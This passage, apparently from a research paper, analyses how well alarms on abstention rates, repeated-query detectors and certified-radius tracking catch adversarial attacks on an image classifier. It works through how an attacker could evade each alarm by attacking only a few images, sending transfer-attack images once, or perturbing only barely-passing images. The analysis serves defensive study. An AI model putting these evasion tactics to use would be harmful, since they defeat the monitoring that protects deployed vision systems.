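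An alarm on the abstention rate can detect an attack on many pictures but may miss an attack on a few. Suppose the system handles 10,000 pictures an hour and abstains on a steady 15% of clean pictures and 33.5% of attacked ones. If a tenth of the pictures are attacked, the overall rate rises to 16.9%, an increase of about five times the usual random variation for one hour. If only one picture in a hundred is attacked, the rate rises by about 0.2 points, and it would take about 34 hours of data for that rise to equal three times the random variation. Bad weather or a dirty camera could easily cause a larger change.

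Alarms for repeated queries would not help much against a pure transfer attack. Hong and colleagues note that Blacklight, a defence that compares incoming queries, can detect most existing black-box query attacks every time. But an attacker who makes each image on a surrogate submits it only once, so there may be no similar images to detect. Tracking certified radii as well as refusals might give an earlier warning, because an attack that reduces the target's lead also reduces the radii of images that still pass. An attacker could avoid this alarm by altering only images that barely pass, since a very small change is enough to force a refusal.
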